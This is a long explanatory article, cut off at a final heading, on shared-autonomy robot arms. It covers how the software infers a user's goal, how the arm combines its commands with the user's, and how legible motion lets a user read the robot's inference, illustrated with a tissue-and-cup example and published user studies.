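# Legible Robot Motion and the Limits of Reading a Robot's Inferences from Its Movement in Shared Control

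## What a user of a shared-control robot can and cannot see

In shared control, a person's commands and a robot's own commands jointly determine the robot's motion. Suppose a person who cannot reach across a table uses a joystick to steer an assistive robot arm towards a tissue that has a cup beside it. The arm's software infers from the joystick movements that she probably wants the tissue, and the arm adds its own movement to the one she commands. But the tissue and the cup lie in almost the same direction, so the arm would move in the same way if the software had inferred that she wanted the cup. She can see that the arm is going roughly the right way, but she cannot tell whether she can let go of the joystick or needs to keep steering because the gripper is heading for the cup.

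The scene comes from *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to introduce an arm that moves to reveal its inference. Other papers describe the same problem with different objects. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) uses a fork and a spoon placed close together. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021), the user brings a coffee cup to a pair of shelves, one above the other, and the paths to them look alike until the arm is close.

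### Shared control and shared autonomy

Shared control lies between manual teleoperation, in which a person at a distance commands every movement, and full autonomy. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the term in the early 1970s for work on space robots. The term "shared autonomy" followed nearly twenty years later, as Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues recount in *Shared Control/Autonomy* (2026). People used the two terms interchangeably from early on, and many still do. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) treats them as synonyms, and *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies "shared autonomy" to any scheme that distributes control authority between an operator and an autonomous system.

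The narrower term "shared autonomy" fits the tissue and the cup better. It means shared control in which the robot must infer the user's goal to help. A wheelchair that only steers its driver around obstacles can share control with her without estimating where she wants to go. The arm on the table needs an estimate of its user's goal before it can help with the reach.

The robot infers the user's goal from their steering instead of relying on them to state it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons for this. The first is that goals often form a continuum, such as where to set an object down or how large a bite to cut, and a user cannot name a point on a continuum exactly. The second is that earlier work suggested collaboration suffers when people have to spell out what they want.

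The software starts with a set of candidate goals, which are the targets it thinks the user might want. On the table these are the tissue and the cup. The set can be larger and less obvious. In the shelf task of Mullen and colleagues it had eight candidates, because the user might want the coffee cup at the front or back of either shelf, and upright or on its side. The software gives each candidate a probability, and these probabilities together are called the robot's belief, a technical term that doesn't imply the robot has a mind. The candidate with the highest probability is the inferred goal, and that probability is the robot's confidence. If the tissue has a probability of 90 per cent and the cup 10, the inferred goal is the tissue, with a confidence of 90 per cent. At 55 to 45 the inferred goal is still the tissue, but the confidence is only 55 per cent.

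The assistive action is the command that the robot contributes. Arbitration is the rule that combines it with the user's command, often as a weighted average. In *A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control*, Losey, McDonald and colleagues (2018) draw arbitration as a knob that shifts control towards the human or the robot.

A user can make a correction, which is input meant to change what the robot is doing or has inferred, or she can release, which means she stops giving input and lets the robot finish. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) reserves the term "shared control" for a human and a robot acting at the same time, and excludes traded control, in which they take turns. By that definition, a user who releases has moved from shared to traded control. A single system may well use both kinds of control.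 For example, the robot arm of Liu and colleagues blends the user's commands with its own while she steers, and takes over completely once the joystick comes to rest.

### Who uses such systems

Assistive robotics is the largest application of shared control. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control and shared autonomy that three robotics venues published between 2020 and 2024. Of these, 49 were about assistive robots, 46 were about general manipulation such as picking and placing, and 35 were about medical robots. The most common input devices were joysticks, keyboards, and similar devices. Hoegerman and colleagues cite more than 24 million American adults who need help with the activities of daily living.

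A person with a motor impairment may control a robot arm with a simple joystick. An arm that can pick things up from a cluttered table has many joints, but the joystick has only two axes, so the user has to switch between modes. In one mode the joystick might move the arm's base, and in another it might turn the wrist. The fewer axes she can operate, the more modes she needs. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, note how demanding this can be. They also note the objection that a fully autonomous arm would remove this work but take away the user's agency.

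*Independence in the Home* (2023) describes a mobile robot with an arm that a person with quadriplegia operates through a wearable interface. The robot's designers limited its help to particular joints so that the user would still feel in control. Shared autonomy is a similar compromise, in which the user decides what the arm should fetch and the robot does part of the work of reaching it.

Teleoperators have other reasons for using shared control. The operators of early space robots had to cope with delayed signals and a poor view of the scene, at a time when no robot could do the work reliably alone. Surgeons use shared control to reduce fatigue, and it has also been applied to exoskeletons, prosthetic limbs and cars. The problem of the tissue and the cup arises when the robot's help depends on a guess about the user's goal and the user cannot see that guess. A surgeon whose robot holds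 the instrument to a path fixed in advance does not have this problem, because the surgeon knows what the help is for.

### Intent and inference

A user watching the robot's arm may want to know where it is going, which goal the robot has inferred for her, how confident it is in that inference, and which other goals it has not ruled out. The arm's movement shows where it is going, at least for the next moment, but may not show the rest.

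Roboticists have done a lot of work on showing a robot's intent, or where it is going, through gestures, gaze, lights and images projected onto the surroundings. For a robot with a job of its own, this is most of what a bystander needs. A worker next to a machine that fetches parts wants to know which bin it will reach into so she can keep her hands out of the way, but she doesn't need to know how it chose that bin. An assistive arm has no goal of its own. It acts on an estimate of what its user wants, and only the user knows whether that estimate is right. Liu and colleagues describe this difference as a shift from legible intent to legible belief.

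A robot can show its intent through movement without showing its inference, because quite different beliefs can produce the same movement. The arm travels forward and a little to the right whether the robot gives the tissue or the cup a 90 per cent probability. It may do the same when the two are equally likely, since that direction brings both objects closer. Javdani and colleagues designed their system to give this sort of help, towards several goals at once, before any one stands out. A user who wants the tissue may therefore see the same movement in all three cases, but she should let go if the robot has settled on the tissue, push back if it has settled on the cup, and add a nudge if it has settled on neither.

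Suppose next that the robot shone a light on its target. The user would learn the inferred goal, but not whether the robot's confidence was 90 per cent or 55. At 55, a few careless pushes might tip the belief over to the cup. Mullen and colleagues make the same argument about a robot setting down a coffee cup. They say that the robot conveys its intent by marking the place where it plans to put the cup, but that to be open about its inference it may also have to display the other places it is considering, and ask for guidance when it cannot decide between them. Their definition of intent is slightly broader than the one above, and includes the most likely goal because the robot is heading for it. Belsare and colleagues also treat the inferred goal and the full belief as two different things for an interface to show. Whether seeing the full belief helps the user is a question for experiments.

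The same gap exists when people teach robots rather than steer them. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the difference between what the robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned. In the paper's example, a person who shows a robot arm how to fit one leg to a chair cannot be certain that it will fit the next leg properly. She can watch it try, but each trial reveals only part of what the robot has learned.

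Abbink and colleagues had already set a standard for shared control that the arm on the table does not meet. They wrote that each party should directly perceive how the other is shaping its intent, without having to wait for the machine's motion to reveal the result. A driver who shares a steering wheel with a computer gets something close to this, because she feels the computer's push in the wheel. The user of an ordinary joystick feels no such push and has to wait to see how the machine moves. But even the driver perceives only the assistive action, not the probabilities that produced it.

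### Two costs of not knowing

Ignorance of the robot's belief costs the user something whether the robot is right or wrong.

If the robot has already understood what the user wants, she may keep pushing the arm toward the tissue because she has no sign that it would get there by itself. The system is meant to spare her this effort, which is considerable for someone who finds each hand movement hard. Steering also ties up her attention. Mullen and colleagues describe a user who would like to know when she has guided the robot enough, so that she can turn to something else, but who instead watches it for the whole task. Hoegerman and colleagues describe the problem in terms of effort: without some communication from the robot, she has no reliable basis for deciding when she can stop.

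A user may be late to notice that the robot has misunderstood her. If she wants the tissue and the arm is moving toward the cup, its motion looks right as long as the paths to both objects are the same. By the time the paths diverge, the gripper is close to the cup, and she must pull it back and across. In many systems, the robot's share of the combined command also grows with its confidence, so when the robot is confident but wrong, she has more of its input to counteract.

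A user who lets go of the joystick early saves herself work when the robot is right, but is slower to step in when it is wrong. A cautious user will tend to keep hold so that she is ready for any mistake, which saves her little work. A robot could therefore infer the goal correctly nearly every time and still relieve its user of less work than its accuracy would suggest.

### The loop between user and robot

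These steps repeat many times a second, thirty on Liu and colleagues' arm. The user pushes the joystick. The software compares her command with what someone reaching for the tissue or someone reaching for the cup would do, and updates the probability it assigns to each goal. It uses those probabilities to compute an assistive action. Arbitration combines this action with her command, and the arm carries out the result.

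The user sees the arm's motion, which combines her input with the robot's but does not show them separately. She has to work out from this motion what the robot has inferred, and how well she can do so depends a great deal on the path. Roboticists call motion legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who does know the goal would expect. When a cup sits beside a tissue, the shortest path to the tissue is predictable but not legible.

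The user chooses her next command based on how she interprets the robot's movement. She may push again in the same direction, correct the robot or release the joystick, and the software uses that command as new evidence of her goal. Her commands can also be ambiguous, since a push towards the tissue is almost the same as a push towards the cup. Unless the software favoured the tissue from the start, it can identify her goal with confidence from the joystick alone only by combining slight differences in direction over many commands. Hagenow and colleagues report that some systems also track the user's gaze for additional evidence.

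## How the robot infers the user's goal and turns it into motion

The tissue and the cup can illustrate each step of the loop, from the user's command to the arm's movement.

### Updating the belief

The software updates its belief with Bayes' rule. It takes the probability it already gives each candidate goal and multiplies it by the likelihood of the command, which is the probability that a person with that goal would steer this way from the arm's present position. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If b(g) is the probability of goal g, x is the position of the arm and u is the user's command, then

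new b(g) = P(u | x, g) · b(g) / Σ P(u | x, h) · b(h)

where the sum runs over every candidate goal h.

To calculate the likelihood, the software needs a model of how people steer. Many systems use the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a person's actions become exponentially more likely the better they serve the goal:

P(u | x, g) = exp(β · R(x, u, g)) / Σ exp(β · R(x, v, g))

Here R is the reward, a score for how well a command serves the goal, and the sum runs over every command v that the user could have given. β is the user's assumed rationality. When β is zero, all commands are equally likely under the model, so the user's command gives no information about the goal. As β rises, the model assigns a higher probability to the user picking the best command.

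The designer must also choose the reward. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020) scores a command by how much nearer it brings the gripper to the goal. Mullen and colleagues use the squared distance that would remain after the command. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) applies the exponential rule to whole paths instead of single commands, so a goal becomes less probable when the user's path so far would be a long detour on the way to it.

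Suppose the gripper is at (0, 0), the cup at (−1, 4) and the tissue at (1, 4), and the software initially gives each object a probability of 0.5. The reward is the reduction in distance, β is 5, and each command moves the gripper by one unit. The user pushes straight towards the tissue. This brings the gripper 1 unit closer to the tissue, but also 0.848 units closer to the cup, because the two objects lie in almost the same direction. The rewards differ by only 0.152. Multiplying this by β gives 0.76, and exp(0.76) is about 2.1. The denominators cancel because the layout is symmetrical, so a person who wants the tissue is about 2.1 times as likely to give this command as a person who wants the cup. The probability of the tissue rises to 2.1/3.1, or about 0.68.

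If the user pushes straight ahead instead, the gripper moves 0.96 units closer to both objects, nearly a quarter of the distance, but the probability stays at 0.5 because the movement doesn't indicate which object she wants.

The evidence becomes stronger as the paths diverge. A second step towards the tissue raises its probability from 0.68 to about 0.89, and a third raises it to about 0.99, but by then the gripper is three quarters of the way there. How fast the probability rises also depends on β. With β at 1, the first step would raise it only to 0.54, and with β at 20, to 0.95. A high β lets the robot help sooner, but one slip of the hand can then make the software assign a high probability to the wrong goal.

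The calculation only compares the candidates with each other. Suppose the user wants a spoon at (3, 4) that is not one of the candidates. Her first step towards the spoon raises the probability of the tissue to 0.85, which is higher than a step towards the tissue itself would raise it. High confidence means that the inferred goal fits her commands much better than the other candidates do, but it may still fit them badly.

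The model of the user can also be wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa saw some people move a robot one joint at a time, which a predictor based on path length would misinterpret. They also noted that when one object stands directly behind another, the best path to the farther object passes the nearer one, so the two goals remain equally probable until the gripper reaches the nearer object. If the user strays slightly from that path, Dragan and Srinivasa's predictor gives the farther object a higher probability.

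### Leaving out the robot's own movement

The update uses only the user's commands. If the software counted the arm's whole movement as evidence, it would treat the robot's own actions as signs of the user's goal. In the example, the tissue has a probability of 0.68 after the user's first step. Suppose she now lets go and the robot takes the next step towards the tissue on its own. If the software counted this step as hers, the probability would rise to 0.89, and another step would raise it to 0.99, although she had given no new command.

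A common shortcut is to predict the user's goal only from where the arm started and where it is now, ignoring the inputs in between. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, warn that this works when the user alone moves the arm, but that with assistance it raises the probability the robot assigns to whichever goal it already rates most likely.

The formula leaves out the robot's action, but the user may steer differently when she sees the arm move. Dragan and Srinivasa found that their software had more trouble predicting goals when the assistance was strong, because people steered less precisely. Javdani and colleagues assume that the user steers as she would without any help, which they acknowledge is a weakness of their model.

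The software also needs a rule for when the user gives no command. In the system of Javdani and colleagues, the belief stays the same and the arm keeps moving. Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, make the belief drift back towards equal probabilities, because a person with a motor impairment may have paused from fatigue or to switch control modes, and her earlier commands gradually go out of date. In 500 simulated trials, this rule identified the goal 87 per cent of the time while the simulated user was giving commands. A standard Bayesian update did equally well, so the rule's advantage lies in how it handles pauses.

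Hoegerman and colleagues treat no input from the user as agreement, but only when the user can see the robot's belief. Their model gives each command a penalty for effort, multiplied by the probability the robot already assigns to the user's goal. Suppose the display shows 90 per cent for the tissue, and a user gains 1 unit of distance by pushing towards the object she wants. The penalty is 0.9 if she wants the tissue, so she has little reason to push, but only 0.1 if she wants the cup, so she has a strong reason to push. If the joystick stays still, she therefore probably wants the tissue. Without the display, the model applies the full penalty for either goal, and a still joystick does not favour either object.

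When a user lets go of the joystick to see what the arm will do, the robot's belief about the user's goal may stay the same, gradually fade or grow stronger, depending on how the designer programmed it to interpret the lack of input.

### From belief to assistive action

After updating its belief, the software can either pick one goal and help with it, or choose an action that suits the belief as a whole.

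Dragan and Srinivasa take the first approach, which they call policy blending. The software predicts the most probable goal, works out how the user would want to move towards it, and blends that movement with her command. They developed the idea further in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). Many systems add a threshold so that the robot does not act on a weak guess. Brooks and Szafir's robot helps only when one goal has a probability above 50 per cent. In the example, it would not help after the user's step straight ahead, but would help with the tissue after her first step towards it.

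Brooks and Szafir also allow for several possible grasps per object. Their software calculates a probability for each grasp and adds these up to get the object's probability. At each step it assumes a 1 per cent chance that the user has switched to another grasp on the same object, but no chance that she has switched objects. If she changed her mind after three steps towards the tissue, her later movements would therefore have to outweigh odds of about 99 to 1 in favour of the tissue before the software rated the cup as more likely.

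Javdani and colleagues developed the other approach, hindsight optimization. For each goal g, the software calculates Q(x, a, g), the cost of taking action a now and then completing the task in the best way. It weights these costs by the belief and chooses the action with the lowest average:

assistive action = the a that minimises Σ b(g) · Q(x, a, g)

An ideal robot would plan for everything it might learn from the user's future commands, but this calculation is too large to do exactly. Hindsight optimization gets its name from a simplifying assumption that the user's goal will be known for certain at the next step. The software can then evaluate each action separately for each goal. Because the method assumes the goal will soon be known anyway, the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants.

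A robot using hindsight optimization moves straight ahead while the cup and the tissue are equally probable. If its cost function is the distance left to travel, the best direction after the user's first step towards the tissue is about 3 degrees to the right of straight ahead, although the tissue lies 14 degrees to the right. At the same point, a policy-blending robot would aim at the tissue. Hindsight optimization therefore helps earlier, but its help is less specific to one goal. The two methods differ less as the robot becomes more certain which object the user wants. They also differ less when the gripper is directly between two objects, because no movement then brings it nearer to both.

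### Combining the two commands

The usual form of arbitration is a weighted average:

motion = (1 − α) · user's command + α · assistive action

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the user has full control, and at 1 the robot does.

The simplest option is to fix α. Mullen and colleagues set it to 0.4 so that the user's command counted for more than the robot's. If the user lets go, her command is zero and the arm moves at only 40 per cent of the speed in the robot's command. A slow arm may look hesitant to her even when the software has inferred her goal with high confidence.

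Brooks and Szafir tested how much work different weights save. Their 27 participants used a games controller to make a robot grasp four objects on a table. Each wore an augmented-reality headset that showed which object to grasp next and, in two of the three groups, the goal that the robot had inferred. A successful grasp took an average of 89 commands without assistance, 85 with α at 0.25, 65 with α at 0.5, and 44 with α at 0.99. Practice probably explains little of this improvement. Everyone did the unassisted round first, but they used the three assisted settings in random order and hardly improved with the lowest.

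Other systems change α with the robot's confidence. Gopinath and Argall kept α at 0 until the probability of the most likely goal passed one threshold, then raised it linearly to a maximum of 0.7 at a second threshold. The thresholds depended on the number of goals. With two goals they were 60 and 70 per cent, so a probability of 68 per cent for the tissue would give the robot a little over half the control. With five goals they were 24 and 28 per cent, so the robot could have 70 per cent of the control while the software assigned the other four goals a combined probability of 72 per cent.

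Some designers measure confidence by distance instead of probability. Dragan and Srinivasa used 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a cut-off beyond which the measure is zero. A goal tends to become more likely as the user approaches it, but when she pushes straight ahead between the cup and the tissue, this measure can rise while the Bayesian probability stays at 50 per cent for each.

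*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) points out that averaging the user's and robot's commands can produce a movement worse than either. If the user steers left of a vase and the robot steers right, the average may go straight into the vase. The same paper distinguishes this direct blending from indirect blending, in which an optimisation produces the shared command. Javdani and colleagues' robot uses indirect blending. Its cost function penalises departures from the user's command, so it needs no separate value of α.

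The robot's command could cancel the user's and stop the arm. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that she can always find a command that moves it, unless the robot is set up to oppose her exactly whatever she does, or to take full control and hold the arm still. The proof does not cover how much effort this takes her.

### Speed, effort and what users preferred

Dragan and Srinivasa tested policy blending with eight students, who controlled a robot by moving their own arms in front of a body-tracking system. Two objects were within the robot's reach, and the student always had to grasp the farther one. In half of the trials, the robot assumed that the nearer object was the goal, so it was wrong until the student's input came closer to the other. In the rest, the experimenters gave it the correct goal. They also varied how hard the object was to reach and compared two kinds of arbitration. In the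 timid mode, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but never became total. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

The average task took about 28 seconds. Tasks with a wrong prediction took 30 seconds longer than those with a right one, hard tasks took 23 seconds longer than easy ones, and the aggressive mode took 19 seconds longer than the timid one. The last figure is an average over tasks in which the robot was wrong half the time. When the robot was right and the object was hard to reach, every student was faster with the aggressive mode. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that the aggressive mode would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16 per cent of cases. This threshold is uncertain because the study had only eight participants, but it suggests how accurate a robot might need to be before taking control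 saves time.

The students mostly preferred the faster mode. But when the task was easy and the robot was right, some chose the slightly slower timid mode because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movement in the aggressive mode without realising that they were no longer steering. Students also said they welcomed the robot's help when they could see that it had inferred their goal correctly.

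Three years later, Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimization with policy blending. Ten people with experience in robotics, but not with this system, used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person picked up every object once with each method. With hindsight optimization, they finished significantly faster (p = 0.006) and gave significantly less input (p = 0.021).

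Participants rated their willingness to use policy blending at 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, and hindsight optimization at 4.1. When asked to choose between the two on a scale from 1 (policy blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), they gave an average of 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that people prefer policy blending, but it also doesn't support the idea that they prefer the faster system. Participants knew they were quicker with hindsight optimization, but one still disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own, and another said it had made movements they didn't expect.

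The recordings help explain the split. A participant who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the task and gave just enough input to direct it to the right object. Participants who preferred policy blending often pushed against the robot, which suggests it was taking a path they would not have chosen.

The two systems compared also differed in when they started helping. Policy blending used the distance-based measure of confidence, so it gave no help until the gripper was near an object, while hindsight optimization helped from the start. Some of the time saved may come from this earlier help rather than from acting on the whole belief. A policy-blending system that used Bayesian probabilities could also have started earlier.

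### Getting more information from the user's commands

The robot can also influence how informative the user's commands are. Suppose the user's joystick has one mode for moving forwards and backwards and another for left and right. In the example, a step forwards leaves the probability that she wants the tissue at 0.5. A step to the right raises it to 0.91, although it brings the gripper only 0.12 units nearer to the tissue. If the software puts the joystick into the left-right mode, her next push will probably reveal which object she wants.

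Gopinath and Argall built a system for what they call intent disambiguation. The software simulates a movement in each direction the user could control and predicts how its belief about the user's goal would change. It favours directions that would raise the probability of the most likely goal and separate it clearly from the others, then switches to the mode that contains the most useful directions. They describe this as "inverse legibility" because it makes the person's commands easier for the robot to interpret.

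Eight people tested the system on a six-jointed assistive arm, using either a two-axis joystick or a headrest with three switches. They could press a button at any time to ask for the most informative mode, and had to do so at least once per trial. With the headrest, they needed significantly fewer button presses than when they did all the mode switching themselves. With the joystick, they switched modes less often, but their requests for help offset that reduction.

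The system did not make the tasks significantly faster. People completed 148 of 160 trials with it and 94 of 96 without it, and nearly all the failures came in the harder task, pouring from a cup and then putting it down. The robot's average share of control was 0.27 with disambiguation and 0.25 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. The clearest benefit was therefore less button pressing for people using the more limited device. Some participants also asked for the informative mode but switched out of it before giving a command, so the software got no information from it.

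A robot could also move the arm to a place where the user's next command would reveal more about the goal. If the gripper were at (0, 3) instead of (0, 0), a single step towards the tissue would raise its probability from 0.5 to more than 0.99. Dragan and Srinivasa suggested that robots might make such movements on purpose. Hindsight optimization does not plan them, but it can have the same effect by moving straight ahead while the two objects are equally probable. The robot then identifies the goal late, when the user has less room to correct a mistake.

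### Learned policies and the disappearance of the explicit belief

All of these methods need a list of candidate goals and a way to score the paths to each one. Some newer systems instead use a neural network that has learned from examples to move the robot. *SAPS* (2026) combines a person's commands with a pretrained vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The network supplies the assistive action directly, so the system can arbitrate between that action and the person's command without estimating the probability that each object is the goal.

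*SAPS* compares three ways to weight the person's command against the network's: a takeover rule, a fixed 50/50 blend, and a rule based on the cosine similarity of the two commands, which measures how closely their directions agree. The fixed blend needs no estimate of confidence. The cosine rule uses this agreement where policy blending would use confidence in a goal.

Agreement can be a poor substitute when the goals are close together. Suppose the user is aiming for the tissue while the network's commands point towards the cup. At the start of the worked example, the cosine similarity of the two commands is 0.88, where 1 means identical directions. If the user does all the steering, the similarity falls to 0.31 after three steps towards the tissue, but by then the gripper is three quarters of the way there.

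A learned system can still detect that a situation is ambiguous. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) combined several learned policies, each proposing a range of directions. When the combined proposals had more than one peak, the software treated this as a decision point and gave the human more control. The method outperformed direct control in reaching and grasping tasks, but the users were simulated, so the results don't show whether real people would notice the handover or know how to respond.

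Some recent robots still compute explicit beliefs about the user's goal. The robot arm that Liu and colleagues described in 2026, for example, gives each candidate goal a probability, which its designers can use to decide how the arm should move. If a network only produces movements, a designer who wants to show the user the robot's inference must first find a way to extract that inference from the network.

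## How an observer infers a goal from motion

While the robot infers a user's goal from her joystick commands, the user watching the arm tries to infer the robot's goal from its path. Much the same mathematics describes both inferences. Dragan and Srinivasa derived the central formula in 2012 for a robot predicting its user's goal. A year later, with Kenton Lee, they used it to describe a person predicting a robot's goal. In this later model, the person only watches and does not control the robot, which has its own goal.

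### The expectation of efficiency

People can read a goal from a movement because they expect movements to be efficient. Psychologists call this expectation the principle of rational action. If a man curves around a table on his way to a door, an observer sees nothing odd. If he takes the same path when there is no table, she starts to wonder whether he is going to the door.

The principle comes from developmental psychology. Gergely, Csibra and colleagues found that infants between six and twelve months old apply it even to simple shapes moving on a screen. The infants could infer the surroundings, the movement or the goal from the other two. In 2005, Kamewari and colleagues reported that infants of six and a half months also attribute goals to a humanoid robot. Liu and Spelke (2016) describe the assumption that agents keep their effort low as a long-standing principle in theories of how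 people understand each other, but regard its origins in infancy as an open question.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into a calculation. Inverse planning works back from an agent's actions to the goal they were planned to achieve. The calculation uses Bayes' rule and a Boltzmann-rational model, as the assistive robot does, but here it represents a human observer's reasoning.

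Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. They told the participants that each dot was an intelligent alien on its way to one of the goals. Each animation stopped before the dot arrived, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

The participants grew more confident as they saw more of the path. While the dot was rounding a wall on the shortest route to both goal A and goal B, they gave the two goals similar probabilities. They settled on one goal when the dot turned towards it. Their ratings also depended on routes that the dot had not taken. When the wall had a gap and the dot went around the wall anyway, they rated B less likely early on, because a dot heading for B would have used the gap.

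The calculation matched these ratings closely. The version that fit best assumed the dot could change its goal along the way. It did better than both a version with one fixed goal and a rule of thumb that used only the dot's latest movement. The experiment gave roboticists a formula they could use, although sixteen people watching dots is limited evidence for a theory of how people interpret a robot arm's motion.

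### Predictable motion and legible motion

Csibra and Gergely distinguished two directions of inference, from action to goal and from goal to action. Someone who sees a woman pour coffee beans into a grinder can infer that she wants coffee, and someone who already knows she wants coffee can predict that she will pour beans into the grinder.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) applied this distinction to robots. It calls motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it helps an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it.

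Predictable motion is also legible when only one object could explain it, as when the tissue is alone on the table. When the cup is beside the tissue, the robot has to bend its path away from the cup to make its goal clear early, so it no longer moves as the observer would expect. Earlier work had tended to assume that predictable motion would be legible.

The word "legible" usually describes handwriting, where the same difference exists. People write a diary in their ordinary hand, as anyone who knows them would expect, but they write more carefully when somebody else has to read a note.

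### The cost function and the goal posterior

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the full mathematical account. It starts with a cost function C, which assigns a number to every path. The cost represents what the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the distance it travels or how close it comes to obstacles. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost. Other paths become exponentially less predictable as their cost rises:

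predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

Here ξ is the whole path from the start to the goal.

For legibility, suppose that the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, and that the observer has seen this part of the path. Bayes' rule works for her as it does for the robot, with P(G) as the prior probability of a goal G:

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(path from S to Q | G) · P(G)

The likelihood is the weighted share of all possible paths from S to G that begin with the part the observer has seen. Each path has a weight of exp(−C), so efficient paths count most.

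Because there are infinitely many paths, the robot cannot add them all up. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore use Laplace's method, which replaces the sum over all paths between two points with a constant times the weight of the cheapest one. This gives

P(G | path from S to Q) = (1/Z) · P(G) · exp(−C[S→Q] − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

V(Q, G) and V(S, G) are the lowest costs of reaching G from Q and from S, and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one. The fraction compares the cost of reaching G by way of the observed path with the lowest cost of reaching it from the start.

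The cost of the robot's path so far, C[S→Q], from its start S to its current position Q, is the same for every goal. It therefore cancels out, and the observer in this model ignores how the robot got from S to Q. With equal priors, the result depends only on the cost of reaching each goal from S and from Q.

### The tissue and the cup again

As before, the gripper starts at (0, 0), the cup is at (−1, 4) and the tissue is at (1, 4). The robot's goal is the tissue, the observer initially gives each object a probability of 0.5, and a path's cost is 5 times its length. Both objects are equally far from the start, so only the remaining distances matter.

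If the gripper takes the straight path to the tissue, it passes through (0.25, 1). From there it is 3.09 units from the tissue and 3.25 from the cup. The difference is 0.158. Multiplying it by the factor of 5 gives 0.79, and exp(0.79) is about 2.2. The observer therefore gives the tissue a probability of 2.2/3.2, or about 0.69.

Suppose instead that the gripper moves diagonally to (1, 1) and then straight up to the tissue. At (1, 1) it is no further forward than before, but it is now 3 units from the tissue and 3.61 from the cup. Multiplying the difference of 0.61 by 5 gives 3.03, and the probability that the tissue is the goal rises to about 0.95. On the straight path, the gripper has to travel about three fifths of the way before the observer is that confident.

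| Path goes through | Distance left to tissue | Distance left to cup | Probability of tissue | Length of whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 1) | 3.09 | 3.25 | 0.69 | 4.12 |
| (1, 1) | 3.00 | 3.61 | 0.95 | 4.41 |
| (3, 1) | 3.61 | 5.00 | 0.999 | 6.77 |

The bent path through (1, 1) is 7 per cent longer than the straight one, so it takes only slightly more time, but its predictability score is more than three quarters lower. An observer who knew that the robot's goal was the tissue would consider the straight path about 4.3 times as likely as the bent one.

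To compare whole paths, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal over the course of the movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the robot's true goal and f(t) is a weight that makes early moments count for more. A simple choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. This weight is largest at the start and falls to zero when the gripper arrives, since its goal is obvious by then. If the gripper moves at a steady speed, the straight path to the tissue scores about 0.74 and the bent path about 0.86.

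### Testing the conflict on viewers

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's 2013 experiment tested whether people see the conflict that the formulas imply. According to the journal version, the researchers made videos of a dot on a screen, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a human, each reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. For each character, they recorded one path that scored higher on predictability and one that scored higher on legibility. To ensure that viewers responded only to the path, they kept HERB's timing and finger movements the same in both videos and cropped out the human's head, since a glance could have revealed the goal.

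The 432 participants, recruited online, were divided between two tasks. In the predictability task, viewers knew the goal. They imagined and drew the path they expected, watched the video, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the motion matched their expectation. In the legibility task, viewers did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came.

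The legible paths scored 6.75 on average and the predictable ones 5.73, a significant difference (p = 0.019). Guessing at random times would have scored about 2.5. The advantage was clear for the dot and HERB but weaker for the human. People who watched the human were usually right but waited longer to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations of how humans move that even a small oddity makes them hesitate.

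Viewers also rated the predictable paths as closer to what they had imagined, by 0.8 points on average. This held for the dot. The researchers report that it held for the human too, but the p-value they print is 0.28, which is either a misprint or not significant. It did not hold for HERB, whose exaggerated reach viewers found at least as close to their expectations as the direct one.

To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object. All five imagined a different path. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would swing wide to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought it would push against the second object for support. The straight line, which was the most predictable path under the cost function, was not obvious to people who had never seen the robot move.

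The experiment therefore showed the conflict most clearly for a dot. The effects were also small, with the type of path explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in both the ratings and the legibility scores. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the small effects mainly to the difficulty of finding the right cost function for each observer.

### Planning a legible path

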